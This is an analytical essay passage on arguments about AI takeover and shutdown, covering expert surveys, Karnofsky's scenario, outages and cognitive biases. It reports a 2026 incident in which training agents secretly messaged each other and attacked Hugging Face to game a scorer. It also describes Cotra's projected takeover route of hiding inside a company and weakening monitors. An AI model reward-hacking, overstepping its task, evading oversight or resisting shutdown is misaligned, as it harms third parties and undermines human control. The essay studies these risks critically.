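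Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends the worry against another objection, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. He argues that extreme power usually isn't much more useful than moderate power, and that trying to get it takes a lot of effort. The museum's agent, for example, would have no use for a billion computers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no limit in space or time, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They also argue that a sufficiently superior AI could disempower humanity with little effort. This last argument assumes a lot, since it applies only to a system that is already far stronger than we are.

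The other objection is that an AI system may have a bundle of competing habits rather than a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system capable of planning would still notice that power is useful. Even a system that couldn't plan might seek power out of habit, because training selects habits that have been useful. This also weakens the argument from evolution, since training, like natural selection, could produce a tendency to protect oneself or gather resources. But the two philosophers claim only that the case for a takeover by misaligned AI is credible, and say that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

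In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals. For example, whether a seat in parliament gives you more power than ten million pounds depends on what you want to do. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because that would serve almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, an AI system's motives depend partly on its abilities, so the absence of power-seeking in a weak system would tell us little about what a much stronger one would do.

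### Do doubters simply not know the argument?

Some people who work on AI safety suspect that sceptics have never come across the idea of instrumental convergence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagreed. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The sample also included doctoral students, a few professional contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on safety.

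Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters, the same two views that divide Pinker from Bostrom. Field calls them "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The first group tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The second group expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

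Among the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

In Field's survey, only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the concept were less likely to think that future AIs would be mere tools, by 29% to 41%, and less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

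The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Since 21% of the sample is about 23 people, the gap between 29% and 41% is about three people. The correlation also can't show that knowledge causes concern. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job. Sceptics may also have heard the argument years ago, found it unconvincing and forgotten what it was called.

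Field's survey included a small experiment on this question. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, including a summary of the problem by Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention the danger. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the reading had made a difference. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that doubters would change their minds if someone explained the argument. People also didn't need the term to have the worry, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

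### Could software without a body win?

The second intuition is that a computer would lose any fight with humanity. Holden Karnofsky tries to refute it in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets motives aside and asks the reader to assume that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He then asks whether those systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

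Karnofsky thinks an AI could be dangerous even if it couldn't invent unbeatable weapons or talk people into anything, as many writers say a superintelligent system would. He imagines an AI about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates of both amounts, he calculates that the computers needed to create the first one could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

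The lack of a body would matter less than it seems, because an AI could hire, deceive or threaten people who have bodies. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could pay human allies to rent property and servers in their own names, and could operate robots and military equipment remotely. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would find that alarming. A human criminal can already use the internet to empty a bank account on another continent.

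This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that software can't affect the physical world, but it is a much less convincing account of how humanity would lose. One weak step is the assumption that the AI systems would all cooperate. Karnofsky considers the objection that rival companies and governments would have their own AI systems, which would keep each other in check. He answers that this wouldn't help if the systems were willing to coordinate against us. But he assumes they are, and Thorstad's objections suggest that this may be the hardest part to establish.

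Another weak step in the argument is the move from money and computers to military victory. The systems would have to acquire factories, weapons and secure buildings without provoking people into shutting down the servers while they still could. Karnofsky calls his description of how they might do this "necessarily speculative". Pinker observes that a plot by an evil genius with an army of robots would have to survive detection, betrayal, blunders and bad luck. Relying on thousands of human helpers would expose a plot by software to similar hazards.

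The number of copies is also a poor measure of strength. It is based on a rough estimate of computing costs, and several hundred million copies of one system would share the same blind spots. A trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest, whereas a human army of that size would include people who had come across the trick before.

Shermer objects more generally that every doomsday story depends on a long series of ifs. He quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who lists five: if we build human-level AI, if it comes to understand fully how it works, if it makes itself superintelligent, if it starts to consume resources, and if we fail to pull the plug. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. The number of steps is therefore little guide to the risk without an estimate of how likely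 each one is. Karnofsky's version also doesn't require superintelligence, and if there are several routes to the same disaster, showing that one is improbable doesn't rule out the others.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Until recently, nearly all of this debate relied on thought experiments and toy programs. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gave both sides a real case to argue about. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

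In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises in hacking. It meant to keep the agents apart. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and many agents given one of these began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They mostly hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

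The investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely. None of the motives they list is a wish to control people.

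The agents therefore did, on a small scale, what instrumental convergence predicts. Access to other people's computers was useful for many exercises, so agents working on different exercises sought it. They also behaved partly as Zador and LeCun would expect. Some agents took part in experiments likely to ruin their own chances, and a few ended their own runs early to get information for the others. The agents broke into a company even though they showed little sign of a survival instinct.

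The incident also weakens the comfort that Thorstad takes from GPT-4o's good answers, because in general, recognising that something was wrong didn't prevent the agents from doing it. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of about 1,300 records found no more than six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would be manipulative.

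The break-in has serious limits as evidence about a takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing score, a small and temporary goal, and they rarely showed any interest in hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. They were also less formidable than the numbers suggest. During the week the investigators studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, and they spent much of their effort evading a check that OpenAI hadn't set up. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Their cooperation makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination look less far-fetched, but these agents came from one company and had similar problems. According to an OpenAI researcher, training had also taught them to collaborate in some situations. Rival companies' systems might not work together so readily.

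OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company didn't intend to release, so the incident is a poor guide to the products people use. It still raises doubts about OpenAI's control over its own agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the attack while its agents were carrying it out.

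The investigators couldn't determine how much further such agents might go. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models, including one of the two involved in the attack, and these models sometimes made mistakes.

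One of them, Ajeya Cotra, has since given a more alarming personal view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to stay hidden inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the systems that monitor them and gradually take over the company's work, until governments and armies depended on AI that the agents controlled. Cotra knows the incident far better than most people, but her percentage is only an impression, and the break-in is not direct evidence of the later steps.

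A reader commenting on her post wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task. That is probably a better description of their motives, but it doesn't make them less dangerous, because an agent that attacks a company to finish its task is what Pinker's critics were worried about.

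## Why does it seem that people could always switch the machines off?

In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents by cutting off their access, which is roughly what most people would expect to happen to any computer that misbehaved. Someone who accepts that an AI system could have both a motive and the means to take power can still point out that it runs on electricity, and that people control the supply. Failing to pull the plug is the last of Winfield's five ifs, and it sounds like the least likely.

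The "controllable tool" group in Field's survey tended to believe that people can always switch an AI off, and a lot of experience supports that belief. Every device people own has a switch, a plug or a battery that runs down. When a laptop freezes, its owner holds down the power button, and the laptop does nothing to prevent it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how control over AI might fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching off is often an effective safeguard. If a model runs on known machines, engineers can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware.

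The owner of a laptop is unusually well placed to switch it off. She can reach the button, needs nobody's permission to press it, and loses at most an hour's work. People who run larger systems may have only one of these advantages.

### Ability, authority and willingness

A cleaner can unplug a server in a hospital basement but has no authority to do so. The hospital's chief executive has the authority, but the record system may run in a supplier's data centres in another state, where she can't reach it. Even if she could stop it with one phone call, she may decide not to, because the wards would have no drug charts that night.

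Being physically able to switch off a machine doesn't always mean being able to stop what it has started. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between a component and the process it belongs to. Several copies of a system may be running at once, and other software or people may already have acted on its output. If faulty software has sent the wrong doses to a thousand pharmacies, switching it off prevents further errors but doesn't recall the tablets they have already dispensed.

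When several organisations run a process together, it is harder to find anyone with the authority to stop it. A hospital, its software supplier and the company that rents out the servers may each be entitled to stop only part of the process.

None of this helps if nobody knows there is anything to stop. OpenAI presumably had the ability and authority to halt its agents in July, but it didn't know about their attack while it was happening. An agent with a reason to avoid shutdown, like the one transcribing the museum's letters, might also hide the evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people don't always have to understand a danger beforehand, since an automatic limit can cut a system off at the first warning sign.

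The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how often any of these obstacles arises. Most of them are ordinary engineering problems that a careful operator could solve. People's willingness to switch a machine off is different, because it can decline even when the switch, the wiring and the chain of command don't change.

### When is it worth pulling the plug?

Suppose shutting a system down causes a loss C, and leaving it on carries a probability p of a loss L. The expected loss from leaving it on is p × L, so shutting it down is worthwhile only when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

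If a disaster would cause a loss of 100 and a shutdown a loss of 2, shutting down is worthwhile once the probability of disaster passes 2%. The operators can then tolerate many false alarms. Acting on fifty warnings would lose them 100, which is what they would save if just one of the fifty were real. If people come to depend on the system and the loss from a shutdown rises to 30, the required probability rises to 30%, even though the system is no safer and the switch works as well as ever. Acting on fifty warnings would now lose them 1,500, and a sensible operator would ignore a warning that had a one in five chance of being right.

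This calculation assumes that a shutdown removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, because copies are running elsewhere or some of the harm has already spread, each required probability doubles.

| Cost of shutdown, when the loss is 100 | Probability needed if shutdown removes all the risk | Probability needed if it removes half the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 2% | above 4% |
| 10 | above 10% | above 20% |
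| 30 | above 30% | above 60% |
| 60 | above 60% | shutdown never pays |
| 100 | shutdown never pays | shutdown never pays |

The model also assumes that the people deciding know the probability. They usually won't, and their disagreements matter more when shutting the system down costs more. If one engineer puts the danger at 5% and another puts it at 20%, they will both want to shut the system down at a cost of 2. At a cost of 10, they will disagree, and the system will stay on while they argue.

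Another assumption is that whoever pays for the shutdown would also suffer the whole loss. If a shutdown costs only 2 and the loss would be 100, a company that pays the full cost but would suffer only a tenth of the loss has no financial reason to act until the probability of the loss passes 20%.

Finally, the decision in the model is a single choice between on and off, made by people who care only about average results. Real operators can pause a system for an hour or switch off part of it, which is less disruptive. People who particularly dread a disaster would also act sooner than the formula implies.

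The size of the loss matters as much as the cost of a shutdown. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, a shutdown costing 30 would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.3%. So heavy dependence isn't a good reason to leave a system running if it has a real chance of ending human control of civilisation. Dependence much better explains why people would tolerate moderate dangers, or a grave danger that they thought almost impossible. People who find an AI takeover absurd do think it almost impossible, so they would see little reason to accept any of the costs of a shutdown. In the case at the bottom of the table, where switching off would be as bad as the disaster itself, a shutdown would never be worthwhile, however large the loss.

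### Machines too necessary to turn off

That case appears in a passage quoted at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in the magazine *Wired* by Bill Joy, who was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The passage assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. It then describes how people might lose control without anyone intending it. They let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running become too complicated for people to make. By then, people depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

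The passage explicitly rejects both stories that people tend to find silly, in which humanity knowingly hands power to the machines or the machines seize it.

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people over 17 years and wounded many more, including Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had published Kaczynski's manifesto under duress, hoping to end the attacks. Joy came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which doesn't name the writer until the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He began showing it to friends and watching their reactions when they learned who wrote it.

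Joy's main fear was of technologies that could copy themselves and get out of hand, such as engineered organisms and microscopic machines, rather than of dependence. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on the Kaczynski quotation when the essay was mostly about these technologies. Joy did take the quotation, along with other passages that disturbed him, to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was talking about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, but the reply also fits Kaczynski's scenario. It isn't obviously comforting, because people who get used to each step may never see a reason to switch the machines off.

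Kaczynski's argument is weaker than it looks if it means that people must choose between keeping all of the machines and keeping none. Permanently cutting off all electricity would kill a great many people, but engineers can still disconnect a faulty substation. Similarly, a society that couldn't survive without computers might easily survive without a particular one. Butler's case for destroying every machine has a similar weakness.

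The claim that the decisions would become too complicated is more troubling. If it were true, people could only replace one machine with another, and they would have no way to judge whether the new one was better. But the passage gives no evidence for this claim.

Kaczynski expected that if humans did keep control, a "tiny elite" would run the large systems, while ordinary people would control only things like their own cars and computers. The large systems could still be switched off, but almost nobody would have the authority to do it.

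### The CrowdStrike outage

Accidents give some idea of how much harm it would do to switch off the world's computers. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for Windows computers. The update made the software try to read data that wasn't there, and the computers crashed. Communications of the ACM quotes Microsoft's estimate that this happened to 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

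CrowdStrike corrected the update within 78 minutes, but it couldn't repair every crashed computer remotely, so staff had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were back within hours and about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals. They had already been probing hospitals' internet services every few hours to look for cyberattacks, so they could see which services stopped responding. Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (about a third) lost at least one service. The researchers examined 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for monitoring unborn babies,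 viewing scans and reading patients' records. About 58% of the disruptions they timed ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days.

These figures show which services stopped responding, but not whether patients came to harm. A scan from outside can't detect whether a nurse has found another way to look up a dose. The study also covered only hospitals that use one company's record software.

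Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe the same night at their own employer, ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in rural North Carolina. Its computers crashed 8,647 times, affecting about 60% of its 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but 729 needed hands-on repair. ECU Health opened a command centre at 5.30 a.m., sent staff who knew both medicine and computing onto the wards, and marked reported machines with sticky notes. Most devices were working again within 24 hours, and the hospitals stayed open throughout.

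Dennis and colleagues, describing their own organisation's success, credit early recognition and a well-practised plan, but luck also helped. ECU Health had given its clinical staff mobile phones a few months earlier, for other reasons, and nurses could use them to give out medicines when the nearest computer wasn't working. The record system survived partly because the update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the system and many of its servers were idle. Even with a plan, news took two hours from the first escalation to reach the executive on call.

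The same fault cost some organisations far more than others. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights over five days. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* that the airline's rivals had benefited. Delta told regulators that it lost $380 million in revenue and spent $170 million on passengers and crews, a total of $550 million (Fortune, 2024).

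An airline might suspect that its scheduling software has a hidden fault that could cost it $5 billion. If a shutdown would cost $550 million, as much as Delta's bill, then under the model the airline should shut the software down only if the probability of the fault is above 11%. If a good backup cut the cost of a shutdown to $50 million, the threshold would fall to 1%.

### When the cloud and the chatbots stopped

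Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out computing power and storage from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Its Northern Virginia region began to fail late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on.

The fault lay in software that keeps a list of the database's network addresses up to date. One program writes plans for the list, and three copies of another program apply them. One copy was running late and replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted that one even though it was now in use. This left the list empty, so no computer could find the database, and the software couldn't correct the mistake without human help.

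Engineers found the source in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. But AWS took about fourteen and a half hours to get most services back to normal, because the first failure had set off others. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had such a backlog that it could no longer make progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they found one that worked. Meanwhile, people ringing companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

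Some fallbacks worked. Customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, although they fell behind. Servers that were already running mostly carried on. But when Amazon's support centre switched to another region, as its designers had intended, a different part of the system sent it bad data and locked out legitimate customers. One data-analysis service turned away some users in every region of the world because it checked their identities in Virginia. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that backups that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same thing, so the number of backups matters less than what each one needs to work.

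The outage also includes two examples of people successfully switching off automation. During the recovery, an automatic safety mechanism kept taking healthy servers out of service, and engineers fixed the problem by disabling it. Afterwards, AWS turned off the faulty address software worldwide until it could add protections. AWS describes this kind of automation as crucial, but it could turn the software off without shutting down the whole cloud.

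A shorter outage hit AI services directly on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI took about 34 minutes to fix a routing error that had shut some users out of ChatGPT, and later had a second spell of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's errors. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours after a failure at a computing centre in Memphis. The centre also supplied computing power to other companies, but nobody had confirmed a common cause.

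During this outage, Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages of a single service are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once. A business that kept Grok as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both. Still, the harm Xinhua reports is disrupted access for some users, which suggests that most people could do without these systems for a morning with little trouble.

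### Can people keep the cost low?

All of these services came back, most of them within a day. An optimist could fairly conclude that C is smaller than Kaczynski imagined and that people can do much to keep it small. Sienicki and Sienicki, who worry about dependence, agree that independent fallback systems, tested procedures for changing over and staff who retain their expertise can make it easier to interrupt a system. ECU Health's phones and Amazon's copies in other regions are modest examples of such measures.

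But recovery in these cases mostly meant getting the same system running again. If people shut down an AI system because it was dangerous, they would have to manage without it until they had a replacement they trusted. Cyberattacks on hospitals may be a closer comparison, since the staff often can't trust the computers even after an attack is over. Hospitals do get through these attacks, but Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures after a successful one, at a cost of about $10 million.

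In another way, accidents make a shutdown look more disruptive than a planned one would be, because they come without warning. People planning a shutdown can choose a quiet night, print the drug charts and bring in extra staff. They would lose most of that advantage if a danger required them to shut down immediately.

A fallback also costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose it costs 1 a year to maintain and cuts the cost of a shutdown from 30 to 2. It saves 28 each time people use it, so it pays for itself only if they need it at least once every 28 years, leaving aside the benefit of acting on weaker warnings. A manager who expects to be in the job for five years may prefer to save the money. Hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers, according to Tully and colleagues, and medical errors are more likely when they do. Staff can also lose the skills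 that a fallback relies on.

Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think the important question is whether people could take a task back from AI in practice, not whether they have a formal right to. An organisation can find out by switching the system off for a day and doing the work another way. A successful trial would be good evidence that it could manage without the system for a day, but weaker evidence that it could manage for a month, because staff can postpone operations, repairs and paperwork much more easily for a day.

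## Why are gradual and unprecedented dangers hard to take seriously?

A manager who has never run a hospital without computers for a month may see little point in paying to prepare for it. Psychologists have studied several habits of thought that could explain this and might also make an AI takeover or gradual disempowerment hard to believe in. People tend to judge how likely something is by the cases they remember. They also underestimate growth that builds on itself, get used to slow changes, and sometimes agree that something is true without feeling that it is.

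Most of the evidence comes from experiments about other subjects, including spelling, epidemics and the weather. It usually applies to AI only by analogy, and the analogy fits some of these habits better than others.

### Judging by remembered cases

The availability heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, point out that it usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. For example, someone can estimate a town's divorce rate quite well by counting her divorced friends, unless her friends are atypical of the town.

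In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. It is easier to think of words that start with K, such as "kitchen", than words with K in third place, such as "joke". In a version where people judged a single letter, paying them for accurate answers made no difference.

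FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, from 2016, in which about 2,900 people made the same mistake. The average error was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

The explanation is less secure than the result. Tversky and Kahneman picked five of the only eight consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. Someone who assumed that consonants are usually more common as the first letter would therefore get all five wrong without trying to recall any words.

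At the end of the paper, in the part most relevant to AI, Tversky and Kahneman discuss events that seem too unusual for the past to be a guide. They suggest that people try to imagine a story leading from the present to the event, and consider the event impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. This resembles the reasoning of someone who can't think how a chatbot could take over a country and concludes that it couldn't. But Tversky and Kahneman present their suggestion as speculation, and none of their ten studies tested it.

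In a 1962 study, Robert Kates found that managers on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. A hospital that recovered from the CrowdStrike outage in a day might similarly prepare only for outages of up to a day.

They also suggest that a chess player thinks of his own plans more easily than his opponent's, so he may expect his opponent to do very little. Someone who imagines pulling the plug on a dangerous AI may likewise picture the machine doing nothing to prevent it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of imagining a machine's brilliant plot in detail and forgetting that people would respond to it.

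People are often sensible to give little weight to dangers that have never happened, but only when those dangers have had plenty of chances to happen. Suppose a dam has stood for 100 years without failing. If its risk of failure were above 3% a year, it would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting that long, so an engineer can be fairly confident that the risk is lower. If the dam has stood for only three years, the same reasoning rules out only risks above about 63% a year. Capable AI agents are much more like the new dam. Their short record gives very little reassurance that the risk is low, though it doesn't show that the risk is high. Even a long record would be a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, since anyone alive to look back would find that humanity had survived, however high the risk had been.

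The Hugging Face break-in gave people a real case to remember, but the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society hardly changed in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that followed. This may count against the idea that remembered cases strongly affect what people believe. But the poll question wasn't about control, and many people may never have heard of the break-in. Hou and colleagues' experiment, which used articles about catastrophe, is closer to a direct test, but its result was inconclusive.

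### Growth that looks slow at first

Tversky and Kahneman also gave people five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median estimate was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest from that result, so they underestimated how large the product would become, especially when the first numbers were small.

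People tend to make the same mistake with exponential growth, in which a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in every period. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year and 4 after two. Someone who sees that it rose by 2 in the second year, and expects it to keep rising by 2 each year, will predict 20 after ten years. It will reach 1,024. The tendency to underestimate such growth is called exponential growth bias.

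In classic experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to estimate, without calculating, how rising series would continue. One was a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. They reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

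A 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the model that fitted the earlier answers. If a series grows by a factor of e^b in each period, people continue it as though the factor were α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles every year, b is about 0.69, so with α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would project growth of about 15% a year. Someone who had watched the quantity reach 4 would predict about 12 for year ten, below even the straight-line guess of 20. If α were 1.1, the prediction would be about 26. As the paper's title says, showing people more of the series didn't improve their forecasts.

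The 1975 study is not reliable evidence by itself. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers have kept citing it for decades. Hamann also treats the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth.

In March 2020, when coronavirus cases were multiplying, researchers asked people to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that people's estimates rose in nearly a straight line and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They made this mistake about the recent past, during an emergency that filled the news. People supported social distancing more after the researchers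 corrected the mistake.

People still underestimated exponential growth later in the pandemic, when many had heard a great deal about it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants, the underestimates were large, particularly on ordinary graphs of an epidemic that was already well advanced. Participants did better with logarithmic graphs, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

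How much people misjudge exponential growth, and whether they guess too low or too high, depends heavily on how the numbers are presented. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, published in 1977, found that people did much better when a series went down instead of up. A country's crowding, for instance, can appear as a rising number of people per square mile or as a shrinking area of land per person. About a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers gave statistically correct answers. In a more recent experiment, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth on an ordinary graph but overestimated it on a logarithmic one.

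Guessing low can also be wise, because nothing grows exponentially forever. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele note in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) that a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a limit, may describe such processes better over the long run. The last column of the table below follows a logistic curve with a limit of 100. The curve's value after t years is 100 / (1 + 99/2^t).

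| Year | Doubling every year | Rising by 2 a year after year two | Doubling at first, with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 91 |

In year two, telling the first process from the last would take very precise measurements. If the limit turns out to be 100, a prediction of 20 will be too low by a factor of about five, and a prediction of 1,024 too high by a factor of about eleven. Knowing about exponential growth doesn't help much if you don't know where the growth will stop.

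Some measures of AI have grown exponentially. In 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents would go from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks in about three years. Someone who saw the length rise from half an hour to one hour, and expected it to keep gaining half an hour every seven months, would predict only three and a half hours by then, and would naturally think talk of AI running a company was premature.

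Americans surveyed by YouGov expect AI to be hardly better at creating software in ten years than it is now. This looks like exponential growth bias, but respondents were comparing AI with professionals, not extrapolating a series, and some may have thought that progress would stop. Even someone who predicted AI's abilities perfectly could reject Karnofsky's account of how it would defeat us, because better performance on software tasks isn't the same as more power over people.

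### When the unusual becomes normal

Gradual disempowerment needn't involve exponential growth. People might lose their influence so slowly that each year looked much like the one before. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so later generations measured the decline from a lower starting point and underestimated the total loss.

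Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast people's idea of normal weather changes. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts that users in the continental United States sent between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about the weather and compared the temperature with that county's temperatures at the same time of year in the 1980s and in later years.

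People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but they soon got used to it. In counties where winters were already cold, temperatures 3°C below the old average attracted no extra comment once they had occurred for more than five years in a row. People seemed to stop commenting on hot, humid weather even sooner, although there was less data on that. They appeared to judge the weather against what they remembered from two to eight years earlier.

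To check whether people had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, even though people had stopped remarking on the weather.

The study shows only what people on Twitter chose to mention, and someone may stop complaining about the heat while still being sure that the climate is changing. Its result for hot weather was also much less clear when the researchers included drier places. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research on suicide rates and emergency-department visits that also suggests people don't adapt to rising temperatures, but that research doesn't show how quickly people's idea of normal changes.

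A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose a town council hands over another 2% of its decisions to software every year. After thirty years, software makes 60% of them. But if residents compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years earlier, they see the same rise of ten percentage points in the thirtieth year as in the tenth.

By contrast, a quantity that doubles every year always looks about fourteen times higher than normal when measured against the same shifting baseline. A shifting baseline could therefore hide a slow transfer of decisions much better than it could hide rapid progress in AI, so the analogy with weather fits gradual disempowerment but not a sudden takeover. Even for gradual disempowerment, there is some evidence against the analogy. 80% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI reducing human oversight, so people still seem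 to notice the change.

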